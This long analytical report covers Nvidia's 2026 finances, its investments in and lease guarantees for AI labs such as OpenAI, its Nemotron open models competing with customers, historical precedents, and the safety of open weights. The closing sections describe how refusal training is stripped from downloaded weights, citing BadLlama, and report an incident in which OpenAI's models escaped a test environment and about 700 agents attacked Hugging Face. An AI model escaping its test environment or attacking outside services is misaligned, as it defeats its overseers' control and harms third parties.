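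The 2026 figures seem to include a real case of this. Nvidia (2026) listed three direct customers above 10% of revenue for the half-year to July 2026, but only one for the July quarter. At least one large buyer must therefore have fallen from about a fifth of revenue in the April quarter to under a tenth in the July quarter. Yet hyperscalers as a group bought 13% more in the July quarter than in the April quarter, and revenue from direct customers based in Taiwan, home to many server manufacturers, rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion. A big user had probably started ordering through a manufacturer, in which case Nvidia lost no sales.

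Nvidia also estimates, from order information and its own sales data, that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue. It says "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers, both in fiscal 2026 and in the first half of fiscal 2027. The company is probably OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but Nvidia doesn't give the amount.

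Hyperscalers brought in $60.1 billion, or 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, in the quarter to October 2026. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, noted that hyperscale revenue had grown by only 13% in the July quarter, compared with 25% for other customers, and argued that Nvidia was financing the buyers who made up for the slower growth. In the October quarter, hyperscale revenue grew by about 23% and the rest by about 18%, so Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers was no longer shrinking.

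### The money Nvidia puts into its customers

In fiscal 2026, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in infrastructure funds and private companies, including AI model makers that buy its chips directly or through cloud providers. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a much higher total, but that total includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities. About three-quarters of the marketable securities Nvidia held at year-end were bonds, largely US government debt, so the headline overstates how much went to partners and customers.

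In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic as part of the deal in which Anthropic committed to rent $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia said that it had still not finalized an agreement with OpenAI and might not reach one. Days later, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round.

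The investments have since grown much faster than Nvidia's sales. It added a net $31.0 billion of private shareholdings in the six months to July 2026, nearly twice as much as in the whole previous year. By then its stakes in public and private companies were worth $99 billion. Not all of these companies are customers (Intel, for one, is mainly a supplier and competitor), but Nvidia also had several other ways of supporting the companies that buy or use its chips:

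| Form of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Promised share purchases | $25 billion | Mostly by January 2027 |
| Agreements to rent capacity that AI clouds can't sell | $36 billion | If the clouds don't find other customers |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia intends to pass on | $20 billion | Until another company takes them over |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | If a cloud company defaults |
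| Lease guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus | Up to $105 billion | If OpenAI defaults |

Nvidia calls companies such as CoreWeave "AI clouds." The amounts are from July 2026, except for the Ohio guarantees, which Nvidia signed in August. The total is about $190 billion, roughly three times Nvidia's net income in the October quarter. Nvidia would pay most of it only if customers failed or demand fell, and it would pay over many years.

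The $36 billion of agreements are a kind of insurance for AI clouds. A cloud buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia promises, typically for six years, to rent any capacity the cloud doesn't sell to another customer at a better price. Nvidia may also receive a share of the revenue from sales to other customers.

Nvidia lists these agreements separately from the $29 billion it has committed to renting computing for its own work. In its July 2026 report, it is more specific about that commitment than it was in the filing behind WIRED's $26 billion figure. It says this rented cloud computing supports research on open models "such as NVIDIA Nemotron, Cosmos, and GR00T", along with software for autonomous vehicles. This supports what Nvidia's executives told WIRED, but Nvidia doesn't disclose how much goes to vehicles or to each family of models. Nvidia is therefore paying some of its chip customers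 to run the machines it uses to develop models that compete with other customers' products.

### How the Ohio guarantee works

The largest item in the table concerns a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI will lease from the developer SB Energy. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI has secured up to about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts expected by 2028. Nvidia is guaranteeing leases for 4.25 gigawatts and has an option to support another 3.8. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia is therefore a shareholder in both SB Energy and OpenAI, as well as OpenAI's guarantor and main chip supplier.

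SB Energy will build the guaranteed part in nine phases. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that phase begins, so Nvidia's exposure starts near zero and rises as the buildings open. It then falls as OpenAI pays over 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may take over the lease, require the landlord to look for another tenant, or start a sale. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but if it couldn't pay its rent, it might not be able to reimburse Nvidia either. The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating.

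Nvidia's filing describes its guarantee for the Ohio data centres as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments", triggered by certain defaults. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, instead reports that it covers the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent. The filing is the better authority, and its terms make Nvidia's fortunes depend more directly on OpenAI's than the news report suggests.

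In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, treats this as the central part of the deal. According to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 earnings call, Huang estimated that a gigawatt of Grace Blackwell capacity brings Nvidia about $30 billion, and that the next generation would bring more. At $30 billion per gigawatt, 4.25 gigawatts would bring in roughly $128 billion in sales, which might explain why Nvidia would accept the deal.

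Nvidia might have won much of that business anyway, so only the sales that exclusivity adds should count. If OpenAI would otherwise have filled a third of the site with other chips, exclusivity adds about $43 billion in sales and $32 billion in gross profit. The guarantee would then pay off if Nvidia's expected loss from a default were below 30% of the $105 billion maximum. This calculation leaves out replacement chips. OpenAI could replace its hardware several times in twenty years, and the exclusivity could cover those purchases too.

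Both companies showed some weakness in accepting these terms. OpenAI couldn't get the leases on its own credit. Nvidia offered its credit in exchange for exclusivity, which it would hardly have needed if OpenAI had no alternative to Nvidia.

The original plan was larger. Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026) described talks in July about a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion to finance chips. The reduced guarantee is $105 billion in Nvidia's filing, but $120 billion in Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026). The Reuters article also cites two people familiar with the matter who say that Kress resisted Huang's growing investments in AI companies. Huang, who favoured the larger deals, returned as chief executive on December 1, so the internal check on this spending may be weaker than it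 was in November.

### Is the financing circular?

Critics of these deals argue that Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, gets its cash back, and owns shares in the lab.

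If the lab succeeds, Nvidia has exchanged $2.5 billion of hardware for shares worth $10 billion or more. If the lab fails, Nvidia writes off the shares, and its earlier profit on the deal becomes a $2.5 billion loss. Meanwhile, investors may have read the sale as a sign of independent demand. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent had this problem after the 1990s boom, when young phone companies to which they had sold equipment on credit went bankrupt.

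The risks also tend to occur together. A fall in demand for AI would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, lower the value of its stakes, leave it with unsold cloud capacity and make defaults more likely. Its profits already depend partly on share prices. Gains on shareholdings were $23.7 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, about 17% of profit before tax.

Nvidia rejects the comparison with earlier booms. In a memo to analysts in November 2025, it argued that it didn't rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue. On that month's earnings call, Huang said financing was up to the customers, and that the large cloud companies were paying for much of the spending from their cash flow. In its July 2026 report, Nvidia also argued that AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand for computing but can't borrow on the terms available to large, established companies. If so, Nvidia's support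 lets customers with real demand buy sooner.

The reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. If every dollar Nvidia invested in private companies in fiscal 2026 had come back as chip purchases, those purchases would have made up 8% of that year's revenue. For the first half of fiscal 2027, the share would be 17%. Both figures are upper limits, because some of the money went to companies that buy few or no chips, and the labs spend much of what they raise on other things. Even at these limits, Nvidia's investments would not explain most of its sales.

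Tunguz puts Nvidia's combined commitments and shareholdings at $581 billion, but nearly half of that is for memory, manufacturing and other supplies. He also notes that the average time customers took to pay rose from 45 to 60 days. Nvidia attributes this to longer terms, of up to a year, for certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings. These buyers need help least, so the delay is poor evidence that Nvidia is keeping fragile start-ups in business.

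Circular financing may be less of a danger to Nvidia than its indirect dependence on the labs it invests in. Microsoft can buy chips without outside financing, but it buys some because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to rent them. If a lab couldn't keep its promise, Microsoft would have spare chips and would order fewer new ones. Nvidia would lose those sales even if it had never invested in the lab.

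In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI data centres. Nvidia could choose to guarantee part of the value of some projects. The agreements would spread the risk more widely, but they aren't binding.

### Does owning part of a lab discourage Nvidia from undercutting it?

Nvidia's $30 billion investment bought roughly 3.5% of OpenAI at a valuation of about $850 billion, so Nvidia's stake loses value if Nemotron takes business from OpenAI. Suppose Nemotron cost OpenAI $1 billion of annual revenue and investors valued OpenAI at 25 times its revenue. OpenAI's value would fall by $25 billion and Nvidia's stake by about $900 million. Nvidia could make up for this with $1.2 billion of additional chip sales, about 1% of its revenue in the October quarter.

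The stake is therefore too small to protect OpenAI. Nvidia also owns shares in open-model developers, including Mistral and Reflection, so when customers move from a closed model to an open one, it may gain on one holding some of what it loses on another.

OpenAI is worth far more to Nvidia as a buyer of chips. Labs spend a large part of their revenue on computing, so a lab that earns less will eventually buy less. In its July 2026 report, Nvidia warned that demand may depend on whether customers, "including those developing open models", can earn enough to keep investing in computing. Customers who leave a lab will still need computing, but they may need less of it if their new model is more efficient.

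The Ohio guarantee could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI became unable to pay its rent. It would cost Nvidia nothing if OpenAI only grew more slowly because businesses used Nemotron for routine work such as sorting invoices. Nvidia therefore has good reason to avoid a price war that would threaten OpenAI's survival, but little reason to stop competing for that routine work.

### The customers' other chips

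The large labs have all arranged to use chips that Nvidia doesn't make. The table lists what they and their suppliers have announced. Announced data centre capacity may take years to build, and some of it is never built.

| Lab | Chips from other sources | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 gigawatts of its own design with Broadcom, from late 2026 to the end of 2029; 6 gigawatts from AMD, starting in the second half of 2026 | 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio from about 2028, plus capacity in other clouds |
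| Anthropic | Up to 1 million Google TPUs, with more than a gigawatt due in 2026; hundreds of thousands of Amazon Trainium2 chips since 2025 | Up to 1 gigawatt initially, through Microsoft |
| Meta | Its own MTIA chips; up to 6 gigawatts from AMD, starting in the second half of 2026 | Millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs over several years |

In October 2025, OpenAI announced its chip with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into working hardware. OpenAI designs the chips and systems, and the two companies develop and deploy them together. A chip for a single customer can leave out whatever that customer doesn't need, and OpenAI said it would build what it had learned from its models into the hardware. But OpenAI has to write much of the software itself and guess several years ahead which calculations its models will need.

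At Huang's estimate of $30 billion a gigawatt, the 10 gigawatts would be worth $300 billion to Nvidia. Spread over the plan's three and a half years, that is about $86 billion a year, or a fifth of Nvidia's current annual revenue. Nvidia would lose less if OpenAI used the chips in addition to Nvidia's rather than in place of them. While Nvidia is short of chips, it can also sell other customers whatever OpenAI doesn't buy.

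Anthropic has the most experience using alternatives to Nvidia's chips. It trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and can send work to whichever is cheapest or available. When Anthropic expanded its use of TPUs in October 2025, Google attributed the decision to the chips' price and efficiency. That month Amazon opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic's use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027, and up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon.

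Anthropic can choose among Google, Amazon and Nvidia, but it still depends on them, and all three also compete with it in some way. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic and sell their own AI models. Having three suppliers does let Anthropic bargain with each. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion less than a month after the TPU announcement, when Anthropic had already shown it could train leading models on other hardware.

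Meta has designed its own chips for several years, mainly for ranking posts and choosing advertisements, tasks that repeat fairly stable calculations billions of times a day. It still buys GPUs for its largest models. In February 2026 it agreed to buy millions of them from Nvidia, along with Nvidia's CPUs, and about a week later it announced the AMD deal. Nvidia's growing interest in open models evidently didn't persuade Meta to stop buying, even though Meta had been the leading American developer of such models.

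### Who moved first?

Nvidia's customers began developing their own chips before Nvidia became a serious developer of language models. Google has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015. Amazon announced Trainium in 2020, and Meta announced its first MTIA chip in May 2023. In September 2023 Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips as part of a deal in which Amazon invested in it. Nvidia released its first, small Nemotron models two months later.

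Nvidia's earlier large language models were mostly meant to demonstrate its hardware and software, and they didn't threaten anyone's business. OpenAI's agreements with Broadcom and AMD and Anthropic's large TPU order all date from October 2025, two months before Nvidia announced Nemotron 3.

When the companies announced these deals, they cited cost, efficiency, hardware suited to their own models and the need for more computing than one supplier could provide. None cited Nemotron, and the reasons they gave are enough to explain the decisions. With Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, a customer that spends tens of billions of dollars can save a great deal by designing its own chip, even if that chip is somewhat worse than Nvidia's.

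The lack of public complaints from AI labs doesn't prove that Nemotron has had no influence on them, because a lab would have little to gain from criticizing a supplier it still needs. Nemotron could make an executive more willing to pay for a second supplier, or less willing to show Nvidia's engineers how the lab's next model works. But the dates make it very unlikely that Nemotron started the move to other chips. Mostly, customers' chips seem to have influenced Nemotron, since reports on Nemotron 4 give those chips as a reason for Nvidia to look for new buyers.

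### Scarce chips as leverage

Nvidia can't make as many systems as its customers want. In its July 2026 report, it acknowledged "certain supply constraints" as it prepared to ship Vera Rubin alongside Blackwell. Nvidia therefore has to decide which customers get systems first, and a few months matter to a lab racing to train its next model. Early access also gives its engineers time to adapt their software before competitors can.

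secwatch.observer lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius as the clouds where the first Vera Rubin systems were shipping in the autumn of 2026. CoreWeave is a company in which Nvidia has invested, so its place on the list fits the suspicion that Nvidia favours its own partners. Google's place doesn't. Google makes the most successful alternative to Nvidia's GPUs and rents it to Anthropic, and it was still among the first to get the new systems. Amazon is missing, but that could have many causes, including the timing of its own orders.

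Some people in the industry have accused Nvidia of using deliveries as a threat. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip start-up Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that customers feared their Nvidia orders would take longer if they were seen buying elsewhere. As a competitor, Ross had an interest in saying so, and he later joined Nvidia when it licensed Groq's technology. Huang said in 2024 that Nvidia allocates its chips fairly and tries not to send them to customers whose data centres aren't ready.

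Nvidia reports that American, British, Chinese, South Korean and EU regulators have requested information on how it allocates supply, and on its investments in and agreements with companies that develop AI models. The US Justice Department has also asked whether Nvidia rewarded customers for buying its networking equipment. None of these authorities has published a finding that Nvidia held back chips from a lab because the lab used another supplier or competed with Nemotron.

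Nvidia would also find it hard to punish one lab. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their Nvidia hardware through clouds, and Microsoft decides who uses the racks it has bought. To hurt one lab, Nvidia would have to restrict a cloud that serves many other customers, including some of Nvidia's largest buyers. It could more easily reward a lab by helping it get a building, a loan or an early delivery.

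Nvidia can also treat customers differently through payment terms. In the first half of fiscal 2027, customers paid it $15.6 billion in advance, about twice as much as a year earlier, while it allowed others up to a year to pay. Such differences are normal when customers' credit varies, but they also let Nvidia offer favours that outsiders can't see.

Nvidia's hold on the supply chain may be a more lasting source of power. Its commitments to suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, rose again from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in the autumn, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia was due to pay $267 billion of the July total by January 2029. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and AMD also need advanced memory and factory capacity, often from the same suppliers, so a lab that designs an excellent chip may still have to wait for parts that Nvidia has already reserved.

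These commitments also make Nvidia more dependent on its customers. It has agreed to buy parts for chips it hasn't yet sold, and it may not be able to cancel all the orders if demand falls. If a large customer moved to its own chips in 2028, Nvidia would sell less but still have to pay for the parts it had ordered. For now the shortage favours Nvidia, because someone else will buy any system a lab turns down. If supply caught up with demand, the labs could use their other chips to bargain for lower prices, and Nvidia would have to worry more about offending them.

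## What happens when a supplier enters its customers' business?

Nvidia has competed with its largest customers before. In 2023 it began selling cloud computing, the main business of several of them. By 2026, according to press reports, it had mostly stopped looking for outside customers for that service, though Nvidia has denied changing its strategy. The cloud companies kept buying its chips throughout. Studies of other suppliers suggest that partners seldom leave a supplier that competes with them unless they have a good alternative ready, but that many of them change what they build.

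### DGX Cloud from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia launched DGX Cloud on March 21, 2023. In the press release, which TMCnet (2023) reprinted, Huang promised customers "instant access" to Nvidia's AI supercomputers. Oracle's cloud was the first to host the service, and Nvidia expected Microsoft and then Google to follow.

Under the arrangement, a cloud company bought Nvidia's chips and installed them in its data centre. Nvidia rented the servers back, added its own software and support, and sold access under its own name. As The Decoder pointed out, the cloud companies didn't strictly lose revenue, because Nvidia paid them for the servers. But Nvidia now dealt directly with the businesses that used its chips.

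AIwire (2023) gave DGX Cloud's starting price as $36,999 a month for eight GPUs, compared with $19,854 for a Microsoft machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. That works out to about $6.30 per GPU-hour for DGX Cloud and $3.40 for the Microsoft machine. The higher price included Nvidia's AI Enterprise software.

Microsoft, Google and Oracle agreed to host DGX Cloud, but Amazon at first declined. It agreed in late 2023, according to The Information's *Why Amazon and Nvidia Are Teaming Up in the Cloud*. As part of the deal, Amazon said it would be the first cloud company to offer Nvidia's new GH200 chips linked by Nvidia's networking equipment. Early access to scarce hardware may have made the competition easier for Amazon to accept, though neither company described that access as a condition of the deal.

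The cloud companies also competed with the service by cutting their prices for H100s and introducing their own managed AI services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort*. Meanwhile, they continued to develop their own chips.

In September 2025, The Information's *Nvidia Steps Back From Cloud Effort to Compete with AWS* reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Nvidia was making less effort to attract businesses to DGX Cloud and would mainly use it for its own researchers. The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research* added that demand had stayed low, partly because of the price, and that Nvidia had put around $13 billion into renting back its own chips. That figure probably refers to the $12.6 billion that Nvidia had committed to cloud agreements but not yet spent as of July 2025.

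Nvidia denied any change of strategy. Alexis Black Bjorlin, an Nvidia executive, said DGX Cloud was fully booked and would keep expanding. Both accounts could be accurate, since Nvidia's own researchers may have been using the booked capacity.

In December 2025, The Information reported that Nvidia had moved the DGX Cloud team into its main engineering organisation, under its head of software engineering, Dwight Diercks. According to Tom's Hardware, the team now mostly supports internal work such as developing AI models and testing new chips. Nvidia never announced the end of the public service, and in September 2026 it still advertised DGX Cloud on its home page as an "AI factory in the cloud".

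Tom's Hardware explains the retreat mainly by the risk of conflict with customers. That is plausible, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed it, and low demand alone would be enough to explain the retreat. The cloud companies could undercut Nvidia, so they didn't need to threaten it. Nvidia paid them rent and had to charge its own customers more than the rent to make a profit. The AI labs can't undercut Nemotron in the same way, because its weights are already free.

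Nvidia has since found less direct ways into the cloud market. It launched DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where cloud companies offer their own GPUs. It also supports smaller clouds with financial commitments, which The Information totaled in October 2026 in *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. These clouds compete with Amazon and Microsoft, but *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) notes that they don't build chips that compete with Nvidia's. By stepping back from competition with the clouds, Nvidia also freed up computing power it had once hoped to sell, and it now uses some of this to develop Nemotron in competition with the AI labs.

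### How Intel tried to reassure its partners

In the 1990s Intel sold most of the processors in personal computers. People had little reason to buy a faster processor without new software and devices that needed one, so Intel depended on other companies to make those products. Those companies had a reason to hesitate, because if one of them spent years creating a successful product, Intel could launch its own version and take most of the profit.

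Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, examined how Intel dealt with its partners' fear that it would enter their markets. Their detailed study of one company relies largely on interviews, so it is better at explaining how Intel made decisions than at measuring the effects of those decisions. They found that Intel did not believe it had the skills to enter every market. It needed partners to keep investing, even though they were right to think that Intel could later squeeze their profits.

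Intel mostly limited its competition to products that contained a new interface, a point where other parts connect to the computer. Controlling the interface helped Intel get new processors into use quickly, while other companies could still make money from the devices that plugged into it.

Intel also organised itself to make its assurances more believable. The Intel Architecture Lab developed connection standards such as PCI and USB, let other companies use them, and didn't have to make a profit from them. Separate divisions sold products that competed with partners', such as motherboards. A promise not to squeeze other companies carries no penalty if broken, but the lab's managers succeeded when the whole market grew, so they had less reason to break it.

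Like Intel, Nvidia gives technology away to increase demand for its chips. But there is little public sign of a similar separation at Nvidia between the engineers who discuss future chips with the labs and those who build Nemotron. Nvidia's chip designers work closely with both its own model teams and Anthropic's engineers, so what a lab tells them could reach the Nemotron team. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but under strict separation the chip designers would lose much of what they learn from the models.

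### What Amazon's sellers did

Amazon sells products on its site alongside other companies, so it can see which of their products do well. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tested how Amazon uses this position. In June 2013 they collected data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered, in categories such as toys, electronics and sports. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

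Amazon preferred successful products. The odds that it would enter were 25% higher for products with an average rating above 4 out of 5 than for products with no ratings. It tended to avoid products that needed more work from the seller, and each additional customer question that sellers answered per month lowered the odds of entry by about 10%.

To estimate the effects, Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon entered with a similar one that it didn't. Prices were about the same in the two groups, but shipping cost $1.84 less on average when Amazon was the seller, and the products sold much better. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering them. (More than 40% of products in both groups lost their original seller, so the additional effect was fairly modest.)

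The effect on the rest of a seller's business was larger. The study compared 954 sellers that had faced competition from Amazon with 1,527 that had not. The affected sellers cut the number of products they offered on the site by 24.1% relative to the others and became slightly less likely to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service. Many evidently responded to competition on one product by relying less on Amazon in general. Amazon may have chosen these products for reasons the data don't capture, but a hidden factor would have to change the odds of entry by at least 30% to explain away the product-level results.

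Nvidia's choice of markets looks similar, since it is aiming Nemotron 4 at work that already earns the labs money and leaving hosting and finished products to other companies. But the 24.1% figure is a poor guide to what the labs will do, because OpenAI and Microsoft are large enough to hurt Nvidia, while an Amazon seller is tiny compared with Amazon. Zhu and Liu caution that powerful partners can retaliate, citing Microsoft's relationship with Intel as an example.

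### How app developers reacted before Google arrived

Partners may react before a supplier enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, measured this among developers of apps for Android, Google's phone operating system. To find cases in which developers expected Google to compete but it hadn't yet done so, they looked at Apple's behaviour. Between 2007 and 2015, Apple added 31 apps or features to the iPhone that competed with outside developers. Google released an Android equivalent for 84% of them, usually after Apple, so an Android developer who saw Apple enter a market had good reason to expect Google to follow.

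The study covers three such markets: flashlights, podcasts, and tools that lock a phone to a single app. It compares changes in the threatened apps with those in other apps over the same period. Developers updated threatened apps 5.1% less and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%. They stayed on Android, where they updated their other apps 4% more and released between 3% and 10% more new ones.

Developers with popular apps, by contrast, increased updates to the threatened apps by 7.8% and to their other apps by 15%. Wen and Zhu had predicted this because a developer with many users might still beat Google, or persuade Google to buy the app instead of copying it.

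Apple and Google gave most of these features away, which makes their case closer to Nemotron than Amazon's is. A lab facing a free model might similarly spend less on its cheap models for routine work and more on difficult tasks that Nemotron can't do. But the labs already put great effort into harder tasks because they compete with each other, so it would be difficult to tell how much of that effort was a response to Nvidia.

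Other studies give reasons not to rely on evidence from three markets alone. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Competing photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release major updates, apparently because Google's arrival drew users' attention to photography apps in general. Nvidia could have a similar effect if promoting open models led more companies to try AI and some of them then bought closed models.

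*Sherlocking* (Leyden 2026) examines 23 cases in which Apple competed with developers in its App Store between 2016 and 2021. Changes in price and quality varied widely, and in many markets developers did not respond meaningfully. Apps similar to Apple's often fared very differently from less similar ones. This suggests looking at each lab's products separately. Anthropic's smallest models resemble Nemotron far more than its largest ones do, so an average effect across the labs could hide important differences between products.

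Customers' responses also depend on whether they have alternatives to the supplier. In *Competing with the platform*, Kapacinskaite (2024) studied how developers responded when Apple introduced its Files app. Developers who also sold on another platform made their products more different from Apple's, while those who sold only through Apple invested more in their existing approach. Developers showed no meaningful response when Microsoft and SanDisk entered the same market, which suggests that Apple's ownership of the store, and not only its size, worried them.

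### 3dfx, Pixel and the cost of leaving

Nvidia once benefited when a rival chip supplier began competing with its own customers. In the late 1990s, 3dfx sold graphics chips to companies that built them into graphics cards for PCs. In December 1998 it agreed to buy one of these companies, STB Systems, and then began to make its own cards. Other card makers could no longer count on getting its new chips, so they turned to competing suppliers, including Nvidia. Two years later, 3dfx agreed to sell its main assets to Nvidia. The purchase of STB was not the only cause of 3dfx's decline, because its products had also been late while Nvidia's improved quickly. But 3dfx's customers could leave easily because another company already had a good chip for them.

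Google's partners had fewer options. Google supplies Android to phone makers for free and earns money from advertising and its app store. In 2012 it bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion, and less than two years later it agreed to sell the phone business to Lenovo. In 2016 it returned to the phone business with its Pixel phones.

Samsung, the largest maker of Android phones, stayed with Android. It had developed an alternative operating system, Tizen, but users wanted apps that Tizen didn't have. Samsung instead set its phones apart with its own apps and services. Google's Pixel has remained small compared with Samsung, which made the competition easier to tolerate. Google also had good reason to keep Pixel small, since it would lose far more if Samsung abandoned Android than it could earn from selling phones.

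Nemotron's effect on the labs has so far been more like Pixel's effect on Samsung, because Nemotron is too weak to threaten most of the labs' business. If Nemotron 4 were nearly as good as the best closed models, the Pixel precedent would be much less reassuring.

### How Nvidia's position compares

The table compares two conditions that seem to matter in these cases.

| Supplier's new product | Did the supplier charge for it? | Could partners go elsewhere? | Main response |
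|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's DGX Cloud | Yes | Partly | Hosted it, undercut it and kept buying chips |
| Amazon's own listings | Yes | Yes, but to sites with fewer visitors | Offered fewer products on Amazon |
| Google's phone features | Mostly no | Partly | Moved effort to other apps |
| 3dfx's graphics cards | Yes | Yes, to equally good chips | Left |
| Google's Pixel phones | Yes | Hardly | Stayed and added their own features |
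| Nvidia's Nemotron | No, apart from optional software | Partly, to other chips | No clear response yet |

The large labs can move some of their work to other chips, so their position is between that of 3dfx's customers and that of Samsung. While chips are scarce, the labs are more likely to keep adding suppliers than to leave Nvidia.

Moving to other chips wouldn't protect a lab from Nemotron. If OpenAI stopped buying from Nvidia, OpenAI's customers could still download Nemotron and run it on other chips, such as AMD's. A boycott would help OpenAI only if it cost Nvidia enough to make it stop developing the models. A graphics-card maker, by contrast, could end its dependence on 3dfx by switching to Nvidia's chips.

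Nvidia also knows some of the labs' private plans, though less than Amazon knows about its sellers. It can tell from large orders roughly how much computing a customer will have and when, and from joint engineering which calculations the customer wants to speed up. The labs don't have to show Nvidia their training data, their unreleased models or their own customers' requests. Zhu and Liu suggest that sellers hide information such as the names of their suppliers from a platform owner. A lab could likewise tell Nvidia less, but then Nvidia's next chip might suit the lab's models less well. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it would also have the site's download records, which would make its position more like Amazon's.

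These comparisons fit the model itself least well, because competitors can build on Nemotron. An Amazon seller gets nothing from Amazon's copy of its product, but ServiceNow used Nvidia's data to build its own model, and Mistral is helping to develop the base model for Nemotron 4. Even OpenAI can study Nvidia's recipes and test the ideas on its own models. Smaller developers that couldn't pay for the research themselves benefit most. The benefit is probably slight for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most to lose from Nemotron, because their models are far ahead of Nvidia's.

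Android may therefore be a better precedent than Pixel. Microsoft charged phone makers for its mobile operating system, while Google gave Android away and let them adapt it. In 2014 Microsoft dropped the fee for phones and small tablets, but by then Android had far more users and apps, and Microsoft eventually gave up on its system. A free product that other companies can adapt can seriously damage a paid competitor. However, Android was at least as useful to most buyers as the system it displaced, and Nemotron is as useful as paid models only for some routine work.

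Nvidia would also find it harder to undo a model release than to withdraw a cloud service. It could stop offering DGX Cloud to businesses and reassign the servers. If customer complaints led it to abandon Nemotron, the copies already downloaded would still compete with the labs' cheaper models until newer models, open or closed, made those copies obsolete.

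## What do Nvidia's open models change for AI safety and regulation?

Nvidia can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. That is a commercial threat to the AI labs and also the main safety objection to open weights. If someone discovered that a Nemotron model could help make a weapon, Nvidia could delete its own copy but not anyone else's. However, outsiders can inspect and test an open model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow. Current Nemotron models are probably too weak to add much to the most serious dangers, but Nvidia wants future ones to be far more capable.

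### What a developer loses control of

A closed lab trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users send, watches accounts for suspicious behaviour, and can fix or withdraw the model. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the refusal training is the only one of these protections that comes with it.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses an open model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. The model has to distinguish the two requests by itself because the network has no provider's filter to catch the second.

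Users can also remove the refusal training. A developer teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities.

With Ultra, a user could skip even that step. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia also released the base model, the version from before post-training, in which Nvidia taught the model to refuse. A base model isn't much use as an assistant, but Nvidia also publishes post-training data and recipes, so a user could post-train the model without the safety examples.

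### The case for releasing the weights

The fullest recent defence of open weights is NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026). The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue against prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

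An incident that month supports part of this argument. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but OpenAI could investigate its own agents and publish a technical report. If a criminal ran 700 agents on a downloaded model, the model's developer might never find out.

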